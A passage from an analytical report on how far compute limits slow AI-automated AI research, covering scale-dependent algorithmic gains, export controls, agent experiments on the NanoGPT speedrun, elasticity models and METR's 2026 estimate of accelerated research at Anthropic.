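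Unpublished methods from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also missing. These methods may have needed more compute, since the companies run some of the largest experiments, though the companies presumably also keep secret some methods that needed little. Leaving out post-training probably made innovation appear to need more compute, because post-training generally used far less compute than pretraining when Barnett wrote. He warned that this might change as companies spent more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

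The compute researchers used also differs from the compute they needed. Under a cap, they would probably test smaller models, stop unpromising runs sooner and run their chips for longer. They might also look for different kinds of innovations. Measuring the compute they used therefore makes the caps look more restrictive than they would be, but nobody knows whether this outweighs the effect of leaving out failures and large-scale tests.

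Barnett's count also gives every innovation equal weight. If a compute cap allowed half of the innovations, that half could account for nearly all of the progress or very little of it.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from individual changes and could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, in a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. For each design, they fitted a curve relating compute to prediction error, which let them compare how much compute the two designs needed to reach the same error.

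To reach a fairly high error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. Reaching a lower error took the Transformer about 27 times as much compute as before, and the LSTM needed 29 times as much as the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute of notable models in 2023 and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

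Most later changes to the Transformer did not behave this way. Undoing four of them together made training only 1.33 times less efficient, and the efficiency loss was about the same at every size tested. Multiplying their separately measured effects would have given a factor of 3.55, so combining gains from separate tests can also exaggerate progress.

The other large change concerns how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. Under a rule from 2020 known as Kaplan scaling, a developer with 100 times as much compute would make the model 29 times as large but use only 3.5 times as much text. Chinchilla scaling, from 2022, increases both about tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the savings from switching to Chinchilla scaling, which gives these values:

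| Training compute, in operations | Savings from Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.1-fold |
| 10^20 | 1.2-fold |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7-fold |
| 10^24 | 18-fold |

A researcher working with 10^18 operations could easily dismiss the improvement over Kaplan scaling as noise. At 10^24 operations, a developer still using Kaplan scaling would waste more than 90% of the training compute.

The third row shows the compute level that Gundlach and colleagues used for 2023. At that level, the two changes together give a gain of about 1,300-fold, out of 3,360-fold for all the changes they counted. Since the gains multiply, they compared logarithms, and log(1,300) is 88% of log(3,360). The other changes contributed a factor of 2.6. For models trained with 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold. Spread over 2012 to 2023, that is about 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold at the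 leading edge.

These totals are extrapolated to runs with more than 10,000 times the compute of the experiments. Changing the difference between the slopes of the LSTM and Transformer curves by 25% can put the total anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even if the curves stay fixed at a point within the tested range. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in each case.

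The share estimated by Gundlach and colleagues could be too low or too high. They assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later papers that put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold and found that it grows with compute. Some evidence suggests that data filtering, by contrast, helps less in larger runs. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably grow with scale, but there is no conclusive test.

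### Finding a method and benefiting from it

Compute can limit algorithmic progress at two stages. Researchers need experimental compute to find a method and show that it works, and developers then need enough training compute to benefit much from it. A method can take little compute to find but help mainly in very large training runs.

The Transformer is the clearest case of an innovation that took little compute to discover but gave most of its benefit after developers scaled up. Eight chips were enough to discover it, and only three of the 27 innovations with measurable totals on Barnett's list took fewer operations. Yet the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, again measured in logarithms. The experiments behind Chinchilla scaling, by contrast, took about 10^23 operations, and its benefit was also hard to see in small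 runs.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of this kind with two sizes of NanoGPT model. The methods they expected to help at any size improved efficiency by up to 3.5-fold when combined. The methods they expected to need scale made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect as the models grew. They note that researchers often develop such methods in small experiments, even though the main benefits appear later.

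Josephson, one of the five authors, wrote in an Epoch AI article that the most valuable improvements are the most expensive to find and validate. A commenter objected that the three largest advances the article identified had all started at tiny scale. Barnett's figure for the Transformer supports the view that such ideas can be found at small scale. It doesn't settle whether they can be validated there, because a lab limited to small runs may be unable to tell an idea as valuable as the Transformer from the many that will never be useful.

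More AI researchers could help at the first stage, by choosing better experiments or predicting from small runs which methods will scale. At the second stage, they can help only by finding methods that suit the available training compute.

Cunningham and colleagues express an extreme version of the second limit as

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is AI capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. The usual assumption is C = A × T, so that better algorithms always help. In their version, improvements in A stop helping once A reaches T.

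| Training compute T | Algorithmic efficiency A | C if A always helps | C under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

In the third row, researchers have made algorithms ten times better, but capability hasn't changed. Doubling training compute then quadruples capability, because the extra chips also let the developer use algorithms it already had. A large stock of unused ideas could therefore build up during a compute freeze and produce a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

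This limit may not be permanent, because labs that expected compute to stay flat could look for methods that get more from small runs. Cunningham and colleagues support this with the thought experiment that researchers could in principle know how to build superintelligence but lack the chips to run their designs well. They suggest this hasn't happened because nobody has much reason to develop methods for computers that don't exist, and nobody could test them.

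The history of successful large models is weak evidence against this argument. The argument depends on there being many tricks that help only small models, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues found few. But the experiments tested components that became standard as models grew, so such tricks had little chance of being included.

Forethought gives another reason why past progress at fixed compute could be a poor guide. Each increase in scale may bring a new set of useful methods within reach. If compute were frozen at today's much larger scale, many of these methods might still be left to find, even if progress at 10^16 operations was slow. But there could also be fewer of them than at earlier scales, so the argument is a reason for more uncertainty about progress under a freeze, rather than for a faster or slower forecast.

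### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, combined both uses of compute in one forecast. They predict the time horizon, METR's measure of task length at a 50% success rate. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and experimental compute is the only input that improves efficiency. With the values that they use in an appendix, the yearly log growth in the horizon is

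0.454 × (growth in training compute + 0.95 × growth in experimental compute)

The 0.454 means a tenfold increase in training compute, with the same methods, makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. If both kinds of compute grow at a log rate of 1.3 a year, close to Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, the horizon doubles about every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes more than 14 months to double.

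Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay for tasks of the same length would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

One part of the model was checked on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which each developer trained models of different sizes with nearly the same methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with some flattening at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

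This check concerns the benefit from training compute, but the effect of experiments on algorithms remains an assumption. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model rules out a software intelligence explosion. When they added human researchers, halving compute growth still reduced growth in the horizon by about 45%. But in that calculation staff grows 1.6-fold a year, so it is weak evidence about a world in which AI multiplies research labor a thousandfold. The forecast estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress if compute is the bottleneck, but it can't help decide whether it is.

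### Export controls as a natural experiment

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. If Chinese and American labs were otherwise alike, comparing their progress could show how much a shortage of compute slows research.

DeepSeek is the usual test case for how much compute algorithmic innovations need. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the company relied on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier U.S. export controls, for its V3 and R1 models. Sanderson and colleagues point out that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for a Llama model that was no stronger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats DeepSeek's success as proof that better algorithms can overcome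 hardware limits.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) disputes that the controls caused this efficiency, since American companies were also making their models more efficient. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have achieved with more chips. Its chief executive has said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money, which suggests he expected to do better without the ban.

The shortage was also milder than the caps Barnett studied. His list includes five innovations that DeepSeek developed in 2024, and four of them took more than 8 × 10^22 operations. He argues that rival countries probably have enough hardware for current algorithmic research, so export controls are unlikely to slow it. DeepSeek's work fits that argument, but because DeepSeek had enough hardware, its work is a poor test of what happens when experimental compute is truly scarce.

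The hardware gap may have become more serious since then. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center. That is only one site, and China's total capacity is hard to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10–20% of China's estimated capacity and notes that owners may keep quiet about their systems, particularly if they use smuggled chips. Chinese companies have also stockpiled chips and rented computing power through the cloud. According to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, Beijing itself ordered a block on imports of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, so American policy is not the only cause of the shortage.

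Progress in algorithms is no easier to measure. Eye on China cites a Stanford estimate that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7% by March 2026. Chinese labs could keep the gap small without discovering new methods as quickly, since they can also learn from published research and others' models. MIRI's high estimate of catch-up progress suggests that catching up can be much easier than leading. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found higher research spending and more patents among firms affected by export controls, but chip patents don't measure progress in AI algorithms.

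A more useful comparison would need records of each lab's chips, staff and original discoveries before and after the controls. For now the evidence is mostly anecdotal, though at least one anecdote points to the second limit, on benefiting from a method. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) reports that a Chinese lab was developing techniques similar to those behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, around the time Sora was released. The lab could apply them only to clips a few seconds long because it lacked the computing power for longer ones.

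## Controlled tests and researchers' judgments

Export controls changed how many chips Chinese labs could buy, but nobody can separate the effect of that change from everything else that changed in the same years. Isolating the effect is easier in a controlled experiment, where the experimenter can fix the task and choose the resources an AI researcher gets. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, mostly on small models that train in minutes.

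### Ten thousand dollars to spend

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set prediction error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, in 82 successive records. METR (2026) used the contest to compare AI agents with people. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

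METR started six models from record 78, which took about 86 seconds, and gave each one 32 H100s for experiments. An agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, and METR counted the cost of both running the model and chip time. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two people who had set 25 of the records and had a language model estimate the hours of work behind every record. These sources suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

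GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR re-ran their solutions. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, which is worth one or two human contributions. Agents typically made quick gains and then slowed sharply, although the newer ones were still finding small improvements after several thousand dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these results are a record of mid-2026. The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress:

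| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. The two human contributors had each spent about $3,000–4,000 on chips for all their records combined, or around $280 a record, compared with about $3,600 worth of their time. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Opus 4.8 used roughly ten times as much compute as they did for the same improvement, so good judgment can save a lot of compute, at least on this task.

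The contrast could also arise because labor and compute are complements. If they are, cheaper labor should raise compute's share of the cost, and the agents' labor was cheap. But the contrast may also reflect other differences between agents and human workers. METR thinks its agents ran experiments inefficiently because they always had so many chips available.

METR varied only the total budget, and each agent decided how to divide it. With 32 chips instead of the eight in earlier runs, agents waited less for results, spent money on thinking at about twice the rate, and seemed to run slightly more ambitious experiments. METR reports this as an informal impression and doesn't compare the speedups in the two setups.

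Another test shows the effect of a fixed supply of chips more clearly. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to improve a similar model on a single H100, with about five minutes for each training run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes in roughly two days and kept around 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Seven hundred five-minute runs take 58 hours, so the chip must have been busy almost constantly. Ten agents sharing it could not have tested more changes without shortening the runs. They could still have improved the results by choosing better changes to test, because 97% of those tried failed.

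Researchers have also varied the number of agents. *AIRA_2* (2026) looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of chip-hours between more agents and longer runs. Under its fitted formula, the best use of a doubled budget is about 1.4 times as many agents, each running for about 1.4 times as long. Every additional agent comes with its own chip time, so the result doesn't separate the effect of labor from the effect of compute.

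*RSIGym* (2026), a test environment, comes closer to what is needed. It counts data generation, model training and evaluation against an agent's budget, and it stops even a training run in progress when the budget runs out. An experimenter can change the budget while keeping the rest of the test the same. Repeating this with one agent, ten agents and a hundred would show how much extra labor helps at each level of compute.

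### Apples out of reach

An agent that stops making progress may need more compute, or it may have found all the improvements it is capable of finding. Cunningham and Shetty describe the second possibility with an apple tree. An agent picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree. If s is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then

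apples remaining = s × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − s) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds those ten times as fast per dollar as a person does. With r_A at 1 and r_H at 0.1 per $1,000, the formula gives:

| Budget | Apples picked by an agent alone | Apples picked by a person alone |
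|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 30% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $3,400. A lab that can use both the agent and the person should switch to the person much earlier, after spending about $1,350, because beyond that point the person finds more apples per additional dollar. Running the agent a second time adds almost nothing, since it can reach only the same branches.

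On a loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty thought that agents in March 2026 could take an algorithm that people had already optimized and add improvements worth between a week and a month of professional work. A more capable model would bring another burst of progress. For AI to keep improving itself without human help, each new model would have to find enough improvements that the previous one couldn't to make the next model more capable still.

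In an early production example from 2025, Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, 23% faster. Google used this kernel in training Gemini, and the speedup cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel therefore took up only about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating its runtime would have saved no more than that. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in growth spurts for this reason. AI quickly improves the parts of training that take little compute to test, and the other parts then limit the total gain.

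AlphaEvolve also recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity by scheduling jobs better. During a compute freeze, better scheduling would be one of the few ways to get more chip time for experiments, but the gains would end once all of a lab's chips were fully used.

As Cunningham and Shetty point out, the apple-picking model leaves out compute, but compute matters for interpreting the tests. METR's agents slowed down even with 32 chips available, which suggests that ability held them back more than compute did. A later model might not slow down at the same point. If it proposed ideas much faster than the chips could test them, the chips would limit its speed, as they did for Karpathy's agent.

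### What a two-minute task leaves out

METR chose the speedrun partly because its results take little compute to check. Confirming a promising change takes eight training runs of about a minute and a half each, or around 1.5 chip-hours in total. METR notes that the value of a change to a frontier model's pretraining may not be clear until after millions of dollars of training. Compute is rarely scarce in the speedrun, where one person can set records using a free online chip, so it doesn't test how badly a shortage would hurt research on the largest models.

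*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, partly because small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. Muon is a good counterexample. It came out of the NanoGPT speedrun in October 2024, where it cut training time by 21%, and developers later used it in Kimi K2, a model with about 8,000 times as many parameters. But the speedrun rewards any change that saves time, whether or not it will help a larger model. The speedrun's maintainer estimated that he could accept about 70% of the ideas from the two best agents in METR's test, but he called the ideas "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

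The contest offers some evidence on whether ideas get harder to find. As the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, each 1% improvement took about the same amount of human effort. In Jones's growth equation, this would put φ close to 1, which would make an explosion much easier. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. In the contest's first months, a 1% improvement cost about $200, less than a tenth of the later cost, mostly because contestants borrowed techniques other researchers had already developed.

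Another limitation is that much of the research at an AI company is harder to score. Agents can try hundreds of small changes because timing shows whether each one worked. In other research, a team may have to decide which abilities to measure, or whether a disappointing result comes from a bad idea or a bad test, before it can optimize anything.

### A trial with four groups

The most direct way to measure σ would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies do this, though they acknowledge that it would be expensive. In a simple version, a lab would divide its teams at random into four groups. One would keep its usual resources, one would get ten times the labor, one ten times the compute, and one ten times both. After several months, the lab would compare how much each group had improved the same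 training recipe. Suppose the results, relative to the teams with the usual resources, were:

| | Usual compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Usual labor | 1 | 2.5 |
| Ten times the labor | 1.43 | 10 |

If σ were 1, the separate effects of labor and compute would multiply to give their joint effect. Here they multiply to only about 3.6, while the teams with more of both made ten times as much progress. Each input was worth much more when the other was plentiful, so they are complements. To find σ, the lab would look for the value of ρ that satisfies

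1.43^ρ + 2.5^ρ = 1 + 10^ρ

This comes from writing out the CES formula for each of the two groups that got more of one input and adding the two equations, which cancels the weights. The combined equation always has the solution ρ = 0, which can be ignored. The other solution is ρ = −1, so σ is 0.5, and the weight on compute is 2/3. With the same weight and a σ of 1, the extra labor would have multiplied progress by 2.15 and the extra compute would have multiplied it by 4.64.

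The lab can use the teams that get more of both labor and compute to check for duplicated work. If ten times as much of each produced only five times the progress, the lab would have to correct the other teams' results for the same loss before solving for ρ.

Such a trial needs large differences in resources. With twice the usual labor instead of ten times, teams would make 1.20 times the usual progress if σ were 0.5 and 1.26 times if it were 1. Differences in luck between teams would easily hide such a small effect unless the lab had a very large number of teams. The trial would also have to last long enough for teams to change how they work. If Davidson is right that bottlenecks ease as researchers reorganize around abundant labor, a short trial would give too low an estimate of σ.

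Cunningham and colleagues suggest making the trial cheaper by using AI labor instead of human labor. A lab could form four groups by running one agent or ten, with one chip or ten. This would also be closer to the automated research that people want to forecast. Copies of an agent might all get stuck at the same level of difficulty, but comparing the four groups would help to distinguish this from a compute bottleneck. If nine more agents added nothing even with ten chips, the agents' ability would be the limit. If they helped a lot with ten chips but very little with one, the limit would be compute.

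An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Answers of 20%, 50% and 100% would imply a σ of 0.5, while 26%, 59% and 100% would imply a σ of 1. Managers' intuitions are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish the two. The survey could still give a reasonable estimate of the weight on compute, but to learn about σ, the lab would have to ask about tenfold or hundredfold changes, which no manager has experienced.

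No AI company has published a trial of this kind. For now, the only statistical estimates of σ in AI research are the inconclusive ones that Whitfill and Wu derived from company budgets.

### Asking the researchers

Researchers often name compute as a possible constraint on automated research. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compute came up in 11 of the 16 conversations that touched on constraints, and data came up in five. Participants disagreed about how serious the compute limit was. Some saw an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more compute, which would not help if compute were frozen, while others saw a physical barrier to explosive growth. Two participants thought validation was the hard part of coming up with ideas, because AI can easily produce many ideas but has to tell the good ones from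 the bad.

Researchers interviewed earlier for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far several small experiments could replace a large one. They also listed the time experiments take to run as a possible bottleneck, separate from the number of chips.

Interviews like these show that researchers take the problem seriously, but they don't measure its size. For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland collected estimates between November 2024 and March 2025 from eight company researchers who were friends of theirs. These researchers expected a roughly sixfold gain if all their colleagues matched the best one. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed fourfold, and they used a factor of only 2.5 in their forecast because real companies already employ many people who are better than the median.

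They didn't report asking these eight people about losing compute, and relied instead on the poll in which six AI safety researchers expected to keep 60% of their speed with a tenth of the compute. The same six expected to work only 1.18 times as fast with ten times their current compute. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median estimate for ten times the compute was between 1.2 and 2 times the current speed.

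If σ were 1 and a cut in compute slowed researchers to 60% of their current speed, increasing compute by the same factor would speed them up 1.67-fold. The safety researchers expected a much smaller gain, which suggests that compute and labor are complements. Their two median answers fit the CES formula with a σ of about 0.63 and a weight on compute of about one eighth, which puts the ceiling at about 37 times today's pace. But safety research often needs less compute than work on frontier models. With the same σ and the two-thirds weight that company budgets suggest, the ceiling is only twice today's pace. The researchers' estimates of their speed with a tenth of the compute also ranged from 20% to 100% of current speed, so neither ceiling is reliable.

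In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting other events. Respondents estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, defined as effective training compute growing as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

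Participants also gave forecasts for a world in which AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. The experts put the probability of a threefold acceleration above 50% only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

These forecasts are about AI progress in general rather than compute limits. Effective compute also grows when companies buy more chips, and both groups thought a big acceleration in chip growth was unlikely. If chips supply half of the growth and continue at their usual pace, algorithms have to improve five times as fast for effective compute to grow three times as fast. A forecaster could therefore give a low probability because they doubted that AI would be good enough at research, expected experiments to be a bottleneck, or thought a fivefold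 speedup was a lot to expect. The pilot came before the past year's improvements in AI agents, so it is better evidence of what people believed in 2025 than of what to expect now.

People find it hard to judge even the conditions they work in. METR urges great caution about reports from technical staff that AI has made them two to four times as productive. Questions about a thousandfold increase in research labor are much harder, because nobody can check their answer against experience. Even the five company researchers in the survey that both Forethought and the *AI 2027* forecasters used gave inconsistent answers. Their estimates for individual improvements multiplied to nearly three times their overall estimate.

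Forecasts can also change a lot without much new evidence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the team behind *AI 2027*, attributes the three- to five-year delay in the team's forecast for automated coding mainly to changes in how it modeled automated research. The surveyed researchers and the forecasters were both imagining a situation that no lab had been in, so even close agreement between them would be weak evidence about σ.

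## Acceleration measured inside AI companies in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) provides some evidence for judging opinions about what fast AI researchers could achieve, because it covers a company that uses them heavily. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI labor caused the speedup, compute can't be a very tight bottleneck yet, since experiments still had to run on chips. But Anthropic was also adding chips, and most of the dispute about METR's finding is over how much they contributed.

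### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR kept a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

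The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

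The estimate also depends on how one treats Claude Mythos, a larger family of models than Anthropic's earlier Opus line. A bigger model can raise scores once without any change in the pace of research. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a one-time jump at Mythos. A jump alone doesn't fit the data, but a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits quite well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single step at Mythos, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

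The new trend on Anthropic's index is about 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15. On Epoch AI's index, tripling training compute has added about seven points. If Anthropic's index works the same way, effective training compute used to grow about tenfold a year and now grows nearly 90-fold. If actual training compute grew fourfold a year throughout, algorithmic improvement rose from about 2.6-fold a year to more than 20-fold. The earlier rate is close to the usual threefold estimate, which slightly supports the conversion from points to compute, but nobody has checked that the conversion still holds for recent models.

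*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

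Outsiders can't check those conclusions. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration and, according to Mowshowitz, its analysis of the various bottlenecks. The public therefore has almost none of the data behind METR's judgment on whether experimental compute holds research back. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

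### How much faster researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, because their speed is only one input. A simple formula for this comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

This is the Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of 0.45 on experimental compute. Labor here means speed, so a value of 4 means that everyone at the company does everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. If compute doesn't change, doubling algorithmic progress takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5 times the labor. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers a labor weight of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible. A weight of 0.7 would lower the requirement to 2.7 times the labor, and 0.3 would raise it to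 ten times. Company budgets suggest a labor weight of one third, which would require eight times the labor. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold, since labor and compute might be complements beyond that.

Doubling overall AI progress takes still more labor. Greenblatt attributes about a third of that progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Algorithms therefore have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2), which takes 5.3 times the labor.

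*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses similar reasoning to work backward from METR's result. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. She assumes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before and gives labor and compute equal weight, so labor must have sped up by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so unless compute grows faster too, the help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that labor now needs to be sped up about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes for everyone else.

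Cotra argues that if AI keeps adding to researchers' speed in this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That depends on each improvement in AI raising research productivity enough to produce the next one. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the threshold for this at a 15% productivity gain per point of capability. METR's data show that the pace rose, but they cover too short a period to show whether the increase is causing further increases.

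Cotra's tenfold figure depends on METR's estimate, so it is at least as uncertain. With Greenblatt's exponents and his one-third share for training compute, an overall speed-up of 1.9 requires 4.7 times the labor, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. A speed-up of 1.4, METR's figure with all developers included, requires only 2.4 times the labor.

### What employees report

Anthropic's staff report numbers in this range and higher. Cunningham and colleagues took their fourfold gain from a March 2026 survey, where it was the median answer for Claude Mythos Preview. By autumn, according to Cotra, staff using newer internal models were informally reporting gains of about twelvefold, which she finds surprisingly close to her own estimate.

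Taken literally, the fourfold figure would make algorithmic progress 2.15 times as fast and overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. The twelvefold figure would make them 3.9 and 2.9 times as fast. These higher speedups are well above METR's central estimate, so either staff exaggerate or ideas have already become harder to find.

Anthropic drew a more modest conclusion from the survey. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the document that accompanies a new model, it wrote that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of progress. A doubling would need roughly ten times as much uplift as the company observed. If "uplift" means the speed of researchers, doubling progress would take 40 times the labor, which implies a weight on labor of only about 0.25. Compute would then be a severe constraint. Redwood Research offers a different explanation,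 that the survey mostly recorded impressions and measured no clear quantity. Greenblatt guessed at the time that employees were working about 1.55 times as fast, enough to speed up algorithmic progress by about 27% and overall progress by less than 20%.

Part of the difficulty is that "productivity" can mean several things. An employee might estimate how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. But they may never have done much of that work by hand, such as making a custom chart for a minor question, so a large time saving can be worth little. Having AI write 90% of the code is also far less useful than making employees ten times as fast, because employees still have to decide what to build and check the result.

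Survey answers are unreliable even when the question is clear. In an earlier METR trial, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) criticized a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no."

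Anthropic has published one figure that doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. Each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate the effect on research productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, eight times the code makes a researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive.

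Kwa found that this result hardly depends on how well coding can replace other research work. If the elasticity of substitution between them is only 0.5, researchers would have moved much of their time out of coding, so AI must have made coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code. The time saved makes them 2.75 times as productive. If the elasticity is 2, coding is only 4.8 times as fast, but researchers spend most of their day on it and are 2.91 times as productive.

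The weak point is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose, and it probably helps most with the least important code. Adjusting for both, Kwa gets about 1.8 to 2.1. His central estimate is 2.5, which by Greenblatt's formula means research is 1.7 times as fast. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions, and the estimate excludes AI's help with thinking, writing and planning experiments. Code output also kept rising after Mythos Preview arrived, so the figure could have been considerably higher by October.

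OpenAI's July 2026 figure instead measures an input: coding inference's share of its research compute, which rose 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, so the increase need not have displaced many experiments. If coding agents now used a fifth of research compute, the other four fifths would still support the earlier number of experiments as long as total research compute had grown by a quarter. The figure shows that OpenAI wants far more AI labor than it did a few months earlier, but not how much its research improved.

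### Who gets credit for the extra experiments

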